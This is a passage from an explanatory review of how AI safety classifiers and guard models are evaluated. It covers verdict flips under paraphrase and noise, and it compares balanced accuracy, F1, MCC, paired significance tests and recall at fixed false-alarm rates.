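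Their hand-written paraphrases, one set of refusals and one of expressions of agreement, each with 15 to 18 sentences, avoid that problem. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" an average score of 0.962 over many user prompts. For at least one prompt, though, the sentence's score differed from the original refusal's by 0.98, nearly the full range. An average over prompts would hide such cases.

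### Training a guard model to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give paraphrases similar scores. For each set of n paraphrases with scores p_1 to p_n, their method computes a target score t and adjusts a small number of added weights to reduce the average distance from it:

loss = (1/n) × Σ |p_i − t|

The formula doesn't use the true label, so nobody has to label any text for training. But a model could then reach a loss of zero by giving every text the same score, which is why the choice of target matters a great deal.

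The median of a guard model's scores for a set of paraphrases can be a better training target than the mean. Suppose the model gives five paraphrases of a harmful response the scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, where a score below 0.5 means "unsafe". Three of the five verdicts are "unsafe", but the mean is 0.52, so training towards it would pull all five verdicts towards "safe". The median, 0.4, would keep the set on the unsafe side.

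Pinneri and Louizos use a more cautious target. Their method converts the scores to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and checks whether the distribution has a long tail. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is a low percentile, such as the 25th, which is 0.3 in this example. If a few score much less safe than the rest, the target is about the 75th percentile. If the distribution is roughly symmetric, the target is about the 40th percentile, slightly below the median.

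Training on the mean produced very stable models. Among the three larger ones, the average flip rate fell to 13.8% in the ambiguous band and to zero in the safe band, compared with 28.7% and 0.08% with the cautious target. But Pinneri and Louizos found that the mean consistently pushed scores upwards, and some models no longer rated anything as confidently unsafe. The models had become more consistent partly by drifting towards "safe". Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses with human safety labels, fell from its starting level by an average of 0.7% for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Training on the median lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

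The next table shows the guard models before and after training with the cautious target. The flip rates are again per set, accuracy and calibration error (ECE) are from BeaverTails, and all figures are percentages:

| Guard model | Flips, first verdict unsafe | Flips, first verdict safe | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.5 → 1.6 | 72.5 → 74.5 | 25.6 → 18.3 |
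| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.3 → 2.9 | 68.7 → 72.0 | 28.3 → 18.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7 → 65.4 | 1.5 → 2.3 | 80.8 → 82.9 | 8.7 → 12.7 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 | 79.9 → 79.8 | 4.7 → 8.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.1 → 1.8 | 47.7 → 49.1 | 48.3 → 44.4 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 | 48.0 → 49.1 | 48.3 → 42.3 |

Accuracy rose in five of the six models, a good result for training without labels. Calibration improved clearly for Llama Guard and a little for ShieldGemma, but it got worse for both Granite Guardian models, which had been the best calibrated before training. ShieldGemma is now much more consistent but still wrong on more than half of the test set.

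Pinneri and Louizos report an average reduction in flips of about 58%, again giving the three bands equal weight. The table supports a more modest conclusion, because responses first called unsafe flipped less often after training, but those first called safe flipped more often in five of the six models. With the invented mixture of 95 safe responses to 5 unsafe ones, Llama Guard 3 8B's overall flip rate would rise from 3.5% to 4.0%.

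The banded rates have another weakness, which Pinneri and Louizos themselves demonstrate. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides the log-odds of every score by a constant. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.64. No score crosses 0.5, so every verdict stays the same, but many responses move from the confident bands into the ambiguous one. For ShieldGemma 2B, this cut the banded average from 35% to 1%, although the same verdicts flipped as before. Sorting flips by first verdict, as in the second table, avoids this problem.

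The gains carried over only partly to styles not used in training (Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk). Verdicts flipped less often for confidently unsafe responses in all six models, but more often for confidently safe ones in three of them. For Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, the flip rate for confidently safe responses rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

### Adding retrieved documents

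She et al. added Wikipedia passages to harmful questions, and the flips they found are easier to interpret because they used per-pair rates and knew the correct label of every question. They took questions from seven public collections and searched Wikipedia for the five passages that best matched each one.

The flip rate averaged 10.9% across the five guard models and ranged from 3% to 24%. She et al. call a flip negative if it turns a right verdict into a wrong one and positive if it does the reverse. On average, 72% of the flips were negative, and the share of harmful questions that the models missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 did worst. Its verdict flipped on 24% of questions, and about 90% of those flips were negative, so it newly missed about 22% of the harmful questions and newly caught about 2%.

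The number of passages made little difference for most models, and one passage was enough to cause many of the flips. Random passages caused fewer flips than relevant ones in three models but more in the other two, so topical similarity doesn't explain the effect either.

She and her colleagues repeated the test on 1,569 harmless questions from two collections that test for excessive caution. The models' verdicts flipped slightly more often, in about 14% of cases, but only 33% of these flips were negative, and most corrected a false alarm. Llama Guard 4, the least stable model on harmful questions, was the most stable on harmless ones.

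Encyclopaedia text most likely pushes verdicts towards "safe", which is wrong for harmful questions but right for harmless ones. The two flip rates, 11% and 14%, are similar and don't show the direction of the change, so a company that saw only the rates would not know that its guard model had started to let more harmful questions through.

She and her colleagues also tested the guard models as output checks. They collected 54,179 responses from eight chatbots and had each guard model judge the same response twice, once with the plain question and once with the question and its passages. The verdicts flipped in 5% to 15% of cases, averaging 8.4%. The models ranked differently than they had on questions. GPT-oss-20B, the second most stable model on questions, was the least stable on responses. Llama Guard 3 went from the most stable of the three Llama Guards to the least.

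The responses had no labels, so She and colleagues read 30 flips per model, 150 in all, and judged 64% of them negative. The share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4. Thirty flips per model is a small sample for comparing models, but it is enough to show that, without labels, a company can't tell from a flip rate whether its guard model got better or worse.

### Flips without any noise

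Language models can give different outputs on identical runs, even at the "temperature 0" setting that is supposed to make them repeatable. This variation, rather than the noise, may explain some of the verdicts that LLaVA lost in UnsafeBench, and it can also add to flip rates.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured this for language models that read a safety policy and judge whether an AI agent complied with it. They reworded the policy without changing its content, and had three annotators certify that the meaning was the same. They also ran the original prompt three times. Their main measure is the difference:

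excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − flip rate between identical runs

The raw rates would have made GPT-5.4-mini look like the judge most sensitive to rewording. It changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after a rewording, but it also changed 6.8% between identical runs, so rewording added only 1.1 points on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.7% between identical runs, and rewording added 3.6 points.

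Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, used a placebo instead. They tested 19 guard models that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe, given the user's request and what the agent has done so far. The placebo added a space at the end of the request and removed double spaces. They compared it with six English rewordings: one with typos, four written by a language model in different styles, and one written by a person. No general-purpose model had an average flip rate more than 1.4 points above its placebo rate, but two of the models built specifically for this job exceeded their placebo rates by 1.8 and 3.5 points.

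One of the guard models, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo and 12.4% with typos. She et al. tested the same model, also at temperature 0, so some of the verdict changes in their study might have occurred even without the passages.

The small effects found by Demirkiran and Ernstberger are consistent with the large ones found by Pinneri and Louizos. In the agent test, only the user's request changed, while most of the guard model's input stayed the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts whether the request was reworded or deleted, so its stability on that test shows only that its verdicts didn't depend on the request.

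### Consistent but wrong

A low flip rate is weak evidence that a classifier is accurate, because a program that labels everything safe has a flip rate of zero, and so does one that labels everything unsafe. By the bound from the start of this section, a flip rate of 24% guarantees some errors, but a flip rate of zero is compatible with any error rate. Without labels, a test can't detect that a model is wrong about both versions of an input, and *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) finds that tests with human labels detect more faults than consistency tests.

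Real classifiers can come close to this extreme. Gemma 4 E2B, a small model in the study by Demirkiran and Ernstberger, changed only 0.9% to 2.5% of its verdicts under the six rewordings, compared with 4.6% to 6.4% for TS-Guard, a model built to check agents' actions. But Gemma 4 E2B flagged very few actions. It caught 12.8% of the unsafe ones, while TS-Guard caught 89.2%. Balanced accuracy was 54.4% for Gemma 4 E2B and 91.0% for TS-Guard, where always answering "safe" would score 50%.

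An overly cautious classifier can also look stable. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi ran five safety classifiers at their default thresholds on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. The classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. A classifier that rejects 92% of them gives most rewordings of a harmless prompt the same wrong verdict.

Rare unsafe items make the problem worse. A classifier that flags 2% of messages before noise and 2% after it can't change more than 4% of its verdicts, however badly the noise affects it. In the earlier test set of 6,998 responses, typos that doubled missed unsafe responses from 31 to 62 would produce an overall flip rate of only 0.4%. Dividing those 31 changed verdicts by the 291 responses that the classifier originally flagged gives 10.7%, which is much harder to overlook and still requires no labels.

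A tester can also make changes that should alter the verdict. *Beyond Accuracy* calls these directional expectation tests, and a program that labels everything safe fails them. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, their judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, at least 99% of them from unsafe to safe, so the policy clearly affected the verdicts. But moving the exceptions to the front of the policy, without changing its content, raised one judge's flip rate 9.1 percentage points above its rate between identical runs. A classifier that passed both kinds of test could still miss a large share of unsafe content, and measuring that share requires labelled examples.

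## The case for balanced accuracy

A labelled test set lets a tester measure how much unsafe content a classifier misses, but plain accuracy can hide the answer when unsafe items are rare. Balanced accuracy, the average of unsafe recall (TPR) and safe recall (TNR), is a common remedy:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

A classifier that catches 80% of unsafe messages and passes 90% of safe ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.85, whether the test set contains fifty unsafe messages or five thousand.

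The idea is older than the name. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published a closely related formula in 1884, and W. J. Youden proposed it again in 1950 for rating medical tests. Statisticians call it Youden's J:

J = TPR + TNR − 1 = TPR − FPR = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The two measures always rank classifiers in the same order. Researchers had used balanced accuracy long before Brodersen and colleagues set out its advantages over plain accuracy in *The balanced accuracy and its posterior distribution* (2010).

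A classifier that ignores the message has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an expected J of 0. If it flags 30% of messages at random, it catches 30% of the unsafe ones and passes 70% of the safe ones, for an average of 50%. A classifier that flags everything or nothing gets the same scores.

With more than two classes, balanced accuracy is the average recall across classes, also called macro recall. Opitz (2024) explains it in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* as the chance of a correct label when one picks a class at random and then a random item from that class. With n classes, guessing scores 1/n on average. An image classifier with recalls of 95% for safe images, 80% for violence, 70% for sexual content and 55% for hate would score 75%, compared with 25% for guessing.

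### Why prevalence drops out

If p is the share of test items that are unsafe, accuracy is a weighted average of the two recalls:

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR

When 5% of the test set is unsafe, recall on the safe examples gets 95% of the weight in ordinary accuracy. Balanced accuracy weights safe and unsafe recall equally, so it equals the accuracy the classifier would have on a test set that was half unsafe.

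Suppose a tester triples the number of unsafe messages by adding more of the same kind. The classifier catches three times as many and misses three times as many, so unsafe recall stays the same. The safe messages haven't changed, so safe recall stays the same too. Accuracy and precision would both change.

Balanced accuracy corrects for the number of unsafe messages but not for their difficulty, so scores from before and after adding messages are comparable only if the new messages are as hard to classify as the old ones. Chu and colleagues used machine-written unsafe messages in building their data set. Adding such messages to a few real ones may change unsafe recall as well as prevalence.

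### A worked comparison

In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 messages are unsafe. On clean text, the classifier catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 95 safe messages. With noise, it catches 20 and wrongly flags 19. The comparison uses three other metrics besides accuracy and balanced accuracy:

- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and unsafe recall, equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.
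- Macro-F1, as in PL-Guard, averages the F1 scores for the unsafe and safe classes.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the verdicts. It runs from −1 to 1, and with TN for true negatives the formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The last column of the table gives the share of unsafe messages below which each metric would be higher with noise than without it, assuming the recalls don't change with that share.

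| Metric | Clean | Noisy | Always "safe" | Higher with noise if unsafe share is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.895 | 0.951 | 0.950 | 16.7% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.687 | 0.712 | 0.487 | 6.9% |
| F1 | 0.432 | 0.449 | 0 | 5.7% |
| MCC | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0 (by convention) | 3.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.850 | 0.690 | 0.500 | never |

With noise, the classifier misses 30 of the 50 unsafe messages instead of 10. Accuracy still rises, because the noise removes 76 false alarms and adds only 20 misses. In another example of this accuracy paradox, a program that labels everything safe has an accuracy of 0.95, well above that of the working classifier on clean text.

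*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the same problem in medical notes and recommends balanced accuracy and F1 as alternatives. F1 would not have helped here, because it combines precision and recall. Unsafe recall halves, but precision improves from 30% to 51%, so F1 rises too.

At a prevalence of 50%, with the same classifier, noise and recalls, noise lowers F1 from 0.84 to 0.56 instead of raising it. A much smaller change in prevalence can also reverse the effect. If 60 of the 1,000 messages were unsafe instead of 50, noise would lower F1 slightly.

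MCC falls by only 0.018, even though the classifier now misses most unsafe messages. At a prevalence of 1%, MCC would rise from 0.225 to 0.248. Balanced accuracy falls by 0.16 at any prevalence.

These numbers were chosen to make the metrics disagree, but on real data the metrics often agree. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, recalculated its results for one benchmark, R-Judge, with four metrics because R-Judge's usual F1 score ignores true negatives. The audit's main conclusions held under all four, and only one exploratory result depended on the choice of metric.

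### The best cases for F1, macro-F1 and MCC

F1 suits an operator whose staff read every flagged message and who doesn't need to know how many obviously harmless messages the classifier passed. A tester can inflate balanced accuracy, but not F1, by adding easy safe items. If someone adds 9,000 greetings to the clean test set and the classifier passes them all, F1 stays at 0.432, but safe recall rises from 90% to 99% and balanced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.90.

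Chu and colleagues compared two versions of their guard model, one trained on data with a natural share of unsafe items and one on balanced data. The first had higher precision, a lower false positive rate and a slightly better F1, but slightly lower recall on unsafe items. If the operator mainly wants to avoid false alarms, the model with the higher F1 is the right choice here. But F1 depends on precision, and precision on a test set matches precision in use only if both have a similar share of unsafe items.

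*Yuvion LLM* (2026), which presents a language model for content safety, uses macro-F1 as its main classification metric because it gives each class equal weight. But Opitz points out that the F1 score for one class still depends on how common the others are. In his account, the best argument for macro-F1 is that it rewards classifiers that have high recall in every class and predict each class about as often as it occurs. Such classifiers should do well on the data at hand and probably on other data too.

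Researchers use the name macro-F1 for two formulas. The usual one averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of those averages. Opitz notes that the results can differ by as much as 0.5. In the invented example, noise raises the first from 0.687 to 0.712 but lowers the second from 0.732 to 0.714. A reader who doesn't know which formula the tester used can't tell what a rise means. Opitz found that only 23.8% of 42 papers describing language-processing competitions gave a formula for their metric.

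The case for MCC comes mainly from biomedical research. Chicco and Jurman (2020) argue in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that accuracy and F1 can look inflated on imbalanced data, while MCC is high only if all four outcome counts are good. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) add in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* that a high MCC guarantees high values for both recalls, for precision and for the share of passed items that are truly negative, while a high balanced accuracy guarantees only three of these four.

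In one of their examples, a classifier catches 100 of 101 positive cases but also wrongly flags 5,000 of 99,900 negative ones. Balanced accuracy is 0.97, but only 2% of the flagged cases are truly positive, and MCC is 0.136. The low MCC is a more useful warning for an operator who punishes a user on every flag. If the operator instead sends flagged cases to a more careful second check, the high balanced accuracy is a fair description, because the classifier has narrowed about 100,000 cases to 5,100 and missed only one positive.

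Chicco and colleagues also derive the relationship between MCC and J. With p again for prevalence and f for the share of items that the classifier flags,

MCC = J × √( p(1 − p) / (f(1 − f)) )

This explains why MCC barely moves in the invented example. Noise lowers J from 0.70 to 0.38, but it also lowers the share of flagged messages from 13.5% to 3.9%. The smaller share raises the square root from 0.64 to 1.13, which nearly cancels the drop in J.

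Because MCC depends on p, it is a poor way to compare results from different test sets, as Chicco and colleagues acknowledge. They describe one classifier with both recalls at 70% on balanced data and another with both at 80% on data that are 5% positive. The second has higher recall on both classes but a lower MCC, about 0.3 compared with 0.4. They recommend J for such comparisons. This objection is weaker for a noise test that uses the same items at every level, because p stays constant. Still, whether MCC rises or falls with noise can depend on how many unsafe items the tester included.

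### Choosing an AI judge

Companies often use a language model as a judge, to label chatbot responses and estimate how often each chatbot breaks the rules. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that companies should choose their judges by balanced accuracy. Most of the researchers work at Meta. If a chatbot's true rate of violations is x, the rate y that the judge will measure on average is

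y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

For two chatbots whose true rates differ by Δx, the measured difference is

Δy = (TPR − FPR) × Δx = J × Δx

J is therefore the fraction of a true difference that appears in the judge's results. In the invented example, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two chatbots would appear as 7 points on clean text but only 3.8 points with noise.

Collot and colleagues give an example with two judges and 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which are violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and passes 85% of the acceptable responses, while Judge B catches 57% and passes 92%. Judge B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1. Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, and Collot and colleagues consider it the better judge.

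The formula gives only the average size of the measured difference and leaves out random error, so the example is weaker evidence than it looks. Judge A flags 19.6% of responses and Judge B flags 11.6%. A share closer to one half varies more from sample to sample, so Judge A's share has more random error. Dividing J by √(f(1 − f)), where f is the share flagged, adjusts for this and gives 1.55 for Judge A and 1.53 for Judge B. The two judges would therefore need almost the same number of responses to detect a small difference between chatbots. At a given prevalence, this ratio is proportional to MCC, so the argument from measuring differences supports MCC at least as well as it supports balanced accuracy.

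Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations, each with three judges and five chatbots. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy ranked the chatbots best in 75.2% of them, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The advantage over accuracy was larger when violations were rare. The simulations did not include MCC, and each judge's true and false positive rates were drawn at random between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were no better than guessing. The judges a company seriously considers are likely to be more alike, so the choice of metric might matter less or more than it did in the simulations.

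Other researchers who evaluate judges have chosen these measures for similar reasons. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses J to rank committees of language models that check database queries, because the mix of correct and incorrect queries doesn't skew it. *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (2026) tests a judge on sets of 26 records, 20 of which contain a fault. A judge that always reported a fault would have an accuracy of 77% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

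### Sampling error with few unsafe items

Balanced accuracy gives a few rare items half of the weight, so it can vary a lot by chance. To calculate the standard error, let n₊ be the number of unsafe items and n₋ the number of safe ones. If the classifier's results on different items are independent, the number of unsafe items it catches follows a binomial distribution, and the variance of the measured unsafe recall is TPR(1 − TPR)/n₊. Safe recall has a variance of TNR(1 − TNR)/n₋. The two recalls come from different items, so the variance of their sum is the sum of the variances. Halving the sum halves its standard error:

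standard error = ½ √( TPR(1 − TPR)/n₊ + TNR(1 − TNR)/n₋ )

For the invented example on clean text, the first term is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032 and the second is 0.9 × 0.1 / 950 = 0.000095. The 50 unsafe messages account for 97% of the variance, although they make up 5% of the test set. The standard error is 0.029, so a 95% confidence interval is about 0.85 ± 0.06. With noise, the margin is ±0.07. Accuracy on the clean messages has a margin of only ±0.02, mainly because it depends mostly on the 950 safe messages.

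Adding 9,000 safe messages of the same kind would leave the margin of error for balanced accuracy at about ±0.06, while adding 150 unsafe ones would halve it to ±0.03. A team that can label only 1,000 messages would get the smallest margin for this classifier, ±0.02, if about 570 of them were unsafe. These figures are a good reason to collect extra unsafe messages for a test set, and doing so doesn't skew balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the share of messages that are unsafe.

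The smaller class is sometimes the safe one. In the test with 26 records, only six had no fault, so one wrong verdict on those six lowers balanced accuracy by 8.3 percentage points. The problem can be worse with many classes. Collot and colleagues warn that rare classes with few or unreliable labels can make the average volatile.

The formula understates uncertainty when measured recall is near 0% or 100%. If the classifier caught all 50 unsafe messages, the first term would be zero, even though 50 successes don't prove that it never misses one. Brodersen and colleagues instead use a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value after the test. If every value of unsafe recall was equally likely beforehand, catching all 50 gives a 95% range from about 93% to nearly 100%.

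### Comparing clean and noisy verdicts in pairs

The scores for clean and noisy text come from the same messages. A message that is hard to classify when clean is usually hard with typos as well, so the two scores tend to rise and fall together from one test set to another. A comparison that treats them as independent, such as checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap, usually overstates the uncertainty of the difference.

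*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for language models before and after compression. If two versions of a model have the same true accuracy, the variance of the measured difference over N items is the share of items that exactly one version gets right, divided by N. In the paper's example, accuracy is about 50% and that share is 10%, so the variance is 0.1/N. Treating the two versions' results as independent would give 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / N, or 0.5/N. The standard error would then be about 2.2 times too large, and the test could miss a real loss of accuracy.

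They recommend a version of McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. For a noise test, let b be the number of items that the classifier gets right only on clean text and c the number it gets right only with noise. The other items don't affect the result. If noise makes no difference on average, each of the b + c changed items is equally likely to fall in b or c.

Suppose mild noise lowers the number of unsafe messages a classifier catches from 40 to 35 out of 50. If it lost five and gained none, the chance of that happening when losses and gains are equally likely is 1/32, or 3%. If it lost 15 and gained 10, the chance of at least 15 losses in 25 changes is 21%. Unsafe recall falls by 10 points in both cases, but only the first is reasonable evidence that noise does harm. Because noise can also help, a tester without a prior expectation should double these one-sided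 probabilities. Five losses out of five then has a probability of about 6%, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard.

The test should run separately on the unsafe and the safe items. The following counts are invented but consistent with the main example:

| Messages | Right only when clean (b) | Right only with noise (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe | 22 | 2 |
| 950 safe | 4 | 80 |
| All 1,000 | 26 | 82 |

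A single test on all 1,000 messages would lead us to conclude with great confidence that noise improves the classifier, which is another example of the accuracy paradox. Separate tests on the unsafe and safe messages give strong evidence that noise lowers unsafe recall and raises safe recall.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they compare two diagnostic tests on the same patients. According to *Compbdt*, which describes a program for such comparisons, they have traditionally compared the two recalls separately, with a paired test such as McNemar's. The paper recommends the Wald test for studies with at most 100 patients and a prevalence of 10% or less.

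The version of the test also matters in borderline cases. McNemar's original uses the statistic (b − c)²/(b + c) and an approximation that works well when many results change. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), a comparison of two language models gave a p-value of 0.049 with the approximation and 0.054 with the exact calculation, on either side of the usual 0.05 limit. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, says that analysts often prefer a compromise, the mid-p version, for small and moderate samples. When only a few verdicts change, it is sensible to publish b and c as well, so that readers can judge the evidence.

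A tester can use the bootstrap to get a confidence interval for the change in balanced accuracy. A computer draws 50 unsafe and 950 safe messages at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and keeps each message's clean and noisy verdicts together. It calculates the change in balanced accuracy and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the tester made several noisy copies of each message, their verdicts should stay together too.

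### Weights, hidden errors and thresholds

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the two error rates but not to individual mistakes. With 950 safe and 50 unsafe messages, one missed unsafe message lowers the score as much as 19 false alarms. If one message in 1,000 were unsafe, the ratio would be 999 to 1. This ratio comes from the mix of safe and unsafe messages in the test set rather than from any judgement about harm, and few people who report balanced accuracy mention it.

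An alternative is expected cost, in which the tester chooses a cost for each kind of mistake:

expected cost = p × FNR × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) argues that this measure is easier to interpret and adapt than F-scores or MCC, and *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends it for all classification tasks. In the invented example, noise adds 20 misses and removes 76 false alarms, so it does net harm only if a miss is worse than 3.8 false alarms. Most operators would probably judge a missed threat of violence to be worse than that, but perhaps not a missed mild insult, in which case the noisy classifier would be better.

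Someone has to set the costs, and people will disagree about them. In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) defends weights that grow with rarity, arguing that in fields such as financial supervision, the effective cost of missing an event increases roughly in proportion to how rare it is. He lists balanced accuracy among the metrics that become unstable for rare events, but it meets his condition for stability, since its trade-off between true and false positive rates doesn't change with prevalence. His argument for these weights probably doesn't apply to harmful messages, because a missed threat does the same damage to its target whether threats are common or rare.

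Averaging also hides which error grew. *StepGuard* (2026) tested guard models that check the actions of AI agents. AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B was right on 98.8% of unsafe actions but only 26.5% of safe ones, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct was right on 22.2% of unsafe actions and 98.9% of safe ones. Their balanced accuracies are about 63% and 61%, although the first blocks most safe actions and the second lets most unsafe ones through. Opitz suggests the geometric mean of the recalls, which penalises such lopsided results more heavily but doesn't show which error is larger either.

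With only two classes, the simplest solution is to report both recalls next to their average. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for safety judges, reports unsafe recall and the false positive rate as separate figures, along with precision, accuracy and F1. Opitz also recommends reporting the recall of each class, because readers can combine the recalls with an estimate of the real prevalence in another setting to predict precision there.

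Finally, balanced accuracy measures performance at only one threshold. In the invented example, it would be 0.69 whether the noise lowered every score but kept the ranking, or scrambled the ranking. A lower threshold for messy text would recover most of the loss in the first case, but no threshold would in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the tester needs the scores and a measure such as AUC.

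The starting threshold can determine whether noise seems to help. Collot and colleagues advise using separate labelled data to choose the threshold with the highest J. At that threshold, noise that raises or lowers all scores equally can't improve balanced accuracy, apart from chance differences between the data sets. But suppose an operator uses a higher threshold, at which the classifier catches 40% of unsafe messages and passes 98% of safe ones. If noise raised every score equally, the classifier might catch 80% of unsafe messages and pass 90% of safe ones. Balanced accuracy would rise from 0.69 to 0.85, although the classifier would be no better at telling unsafe messages from safe ones.

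## The case for fixed false-alarm rates and real prevalence

If a classifier's false positive rate (FPR) rises from 0.1% to 1%, its balanced accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point. For a chatbot that receives a million safe messages a day, the same change raises daily false alarms from 1,000 to 10,000. Nearly all real traffic is safe, so even a small FPR can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Some researchers conclude that a deployed classifier has to run at a very low FPR, and that only its performance at such rates matters. The tester should first decide how many false alarms the operator can tolerate, then measure how much unsafe content the classifier catches within that limit.

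Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) write in *Reasoning's Razor* that many real systems need a false-alarm rate below 1%. They point out that flagging 10% of harmless queries would block legitimate requests from millions of users and might drive some of them away.

### Recall within a false-alarm limit

To measure unsafe recall at a fixed FPR, the tester sets the threshold so that no more than the chosen share of safe items score above it. With 2,000 safe items and a limit of 1%, the threshold allows 20 false alarms. If 310 of 500 unsafe items also score above it, recall at 1% FPR is 62%.

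Partial AUC covers a range of strict thresholds instead of one. It is the area under the ROC curve between an FPR of zero and a limit α, and dividing it by α gives the average recall over that range:

average recall up to α = (1/α) × ∫₀^α TPR d(FPR)

The region below 1% FPR has little effect on the full AUC. It takes up a hundredth of the plot's width, so a classifier with recall 35 points higher than another's throughout that region would gain only 0.0035 in AUC from it. Partial AUC has the drawback that someone has to choose α, and when two curves cross, a slightly different α can reverse the ranking.

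Noise can change the FPR at a given threshold. Suppose a threshold gives 1% FPR and 80% recall on clean text, but 4% FPR and 82% recall on text with typos. Resetting the threshold on the noisy text to bring FPR back to 1% might lower recall to 60%. That drop in recall from 80% to 60% shows how much the typos damaged the classifier's ranking, but users would experience the 4% FPR and 82% recall, because the threshold in use stays the same. Testers should therefore report FPR and recall on the noisy text at the original threshold.

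### From error rates to precision

With π for the prevalence of unsafe messages in real traffic, precision follows from the two error rates:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The table compares two invented classifiers on a million messages, of which 0.1% are unsafe:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recall | 90% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.900 |
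| Unsafe messages caught | 900 | 800 |
| Safe messages flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8% | 44% |

A has the higher balanced accuracy, but more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. It catches 100 more unsafe messages than B and raises 8,991 more false alarms, or about 90 for each extra catch. An operator might accept that when screening for attack plans, but almost certainly not when screening for insults.

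The same formula is easier to use as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

Raising recall from 80% to 90% increases the odds that a flag is correct by an eighth, while halving the false-positive rate (FPR) doubles them. At a prevalence of 0.1%, even a classifier that caught every unsafe message would need an FPR of about 0.1% for half of its flags to be correct.

Small effects of noise therefore matter more than they appear to. If typos tripled B's FPR to 0.3% without changing its recall, balanced accuracy would fall by only 0.001, but precision would fall from 44% to 21%.

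### Guard models that reason

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Chegini and colleagues tested whether this helps at strict thresholds. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a public collection of safety examples with written reasoning, then ran it on nine sets of prompts and responses, with and without the reasoning step. They scored each example using the probabilities of the words "Safe" and "Unsafe".

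Reasoning raised average accuracy from about 77% to 81%, but it cut recall at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) from 40.0% to 13.8%. At the default threshold of 0.5, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. Even at 5% FPR, its recall was only 46.0%.

The cause seems to be overconfidence. As the model reasons, its score drifts towards 0 or 1, even when it is wrong. In one example, a model without the safety training gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe at first and 99% by the end of its reasoning. To exclude such mistakes, the tester has to raise the threshold so far that it also excludes many correct detections.

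The size of the effect varies a lot. Among models without safety training, reasoning lowered average recall at 1% FPR from 33.5% to 21.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 32.6% to 30.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. Averaging the scores from both modes recovered most or all of the loss, but requires running the model twice.

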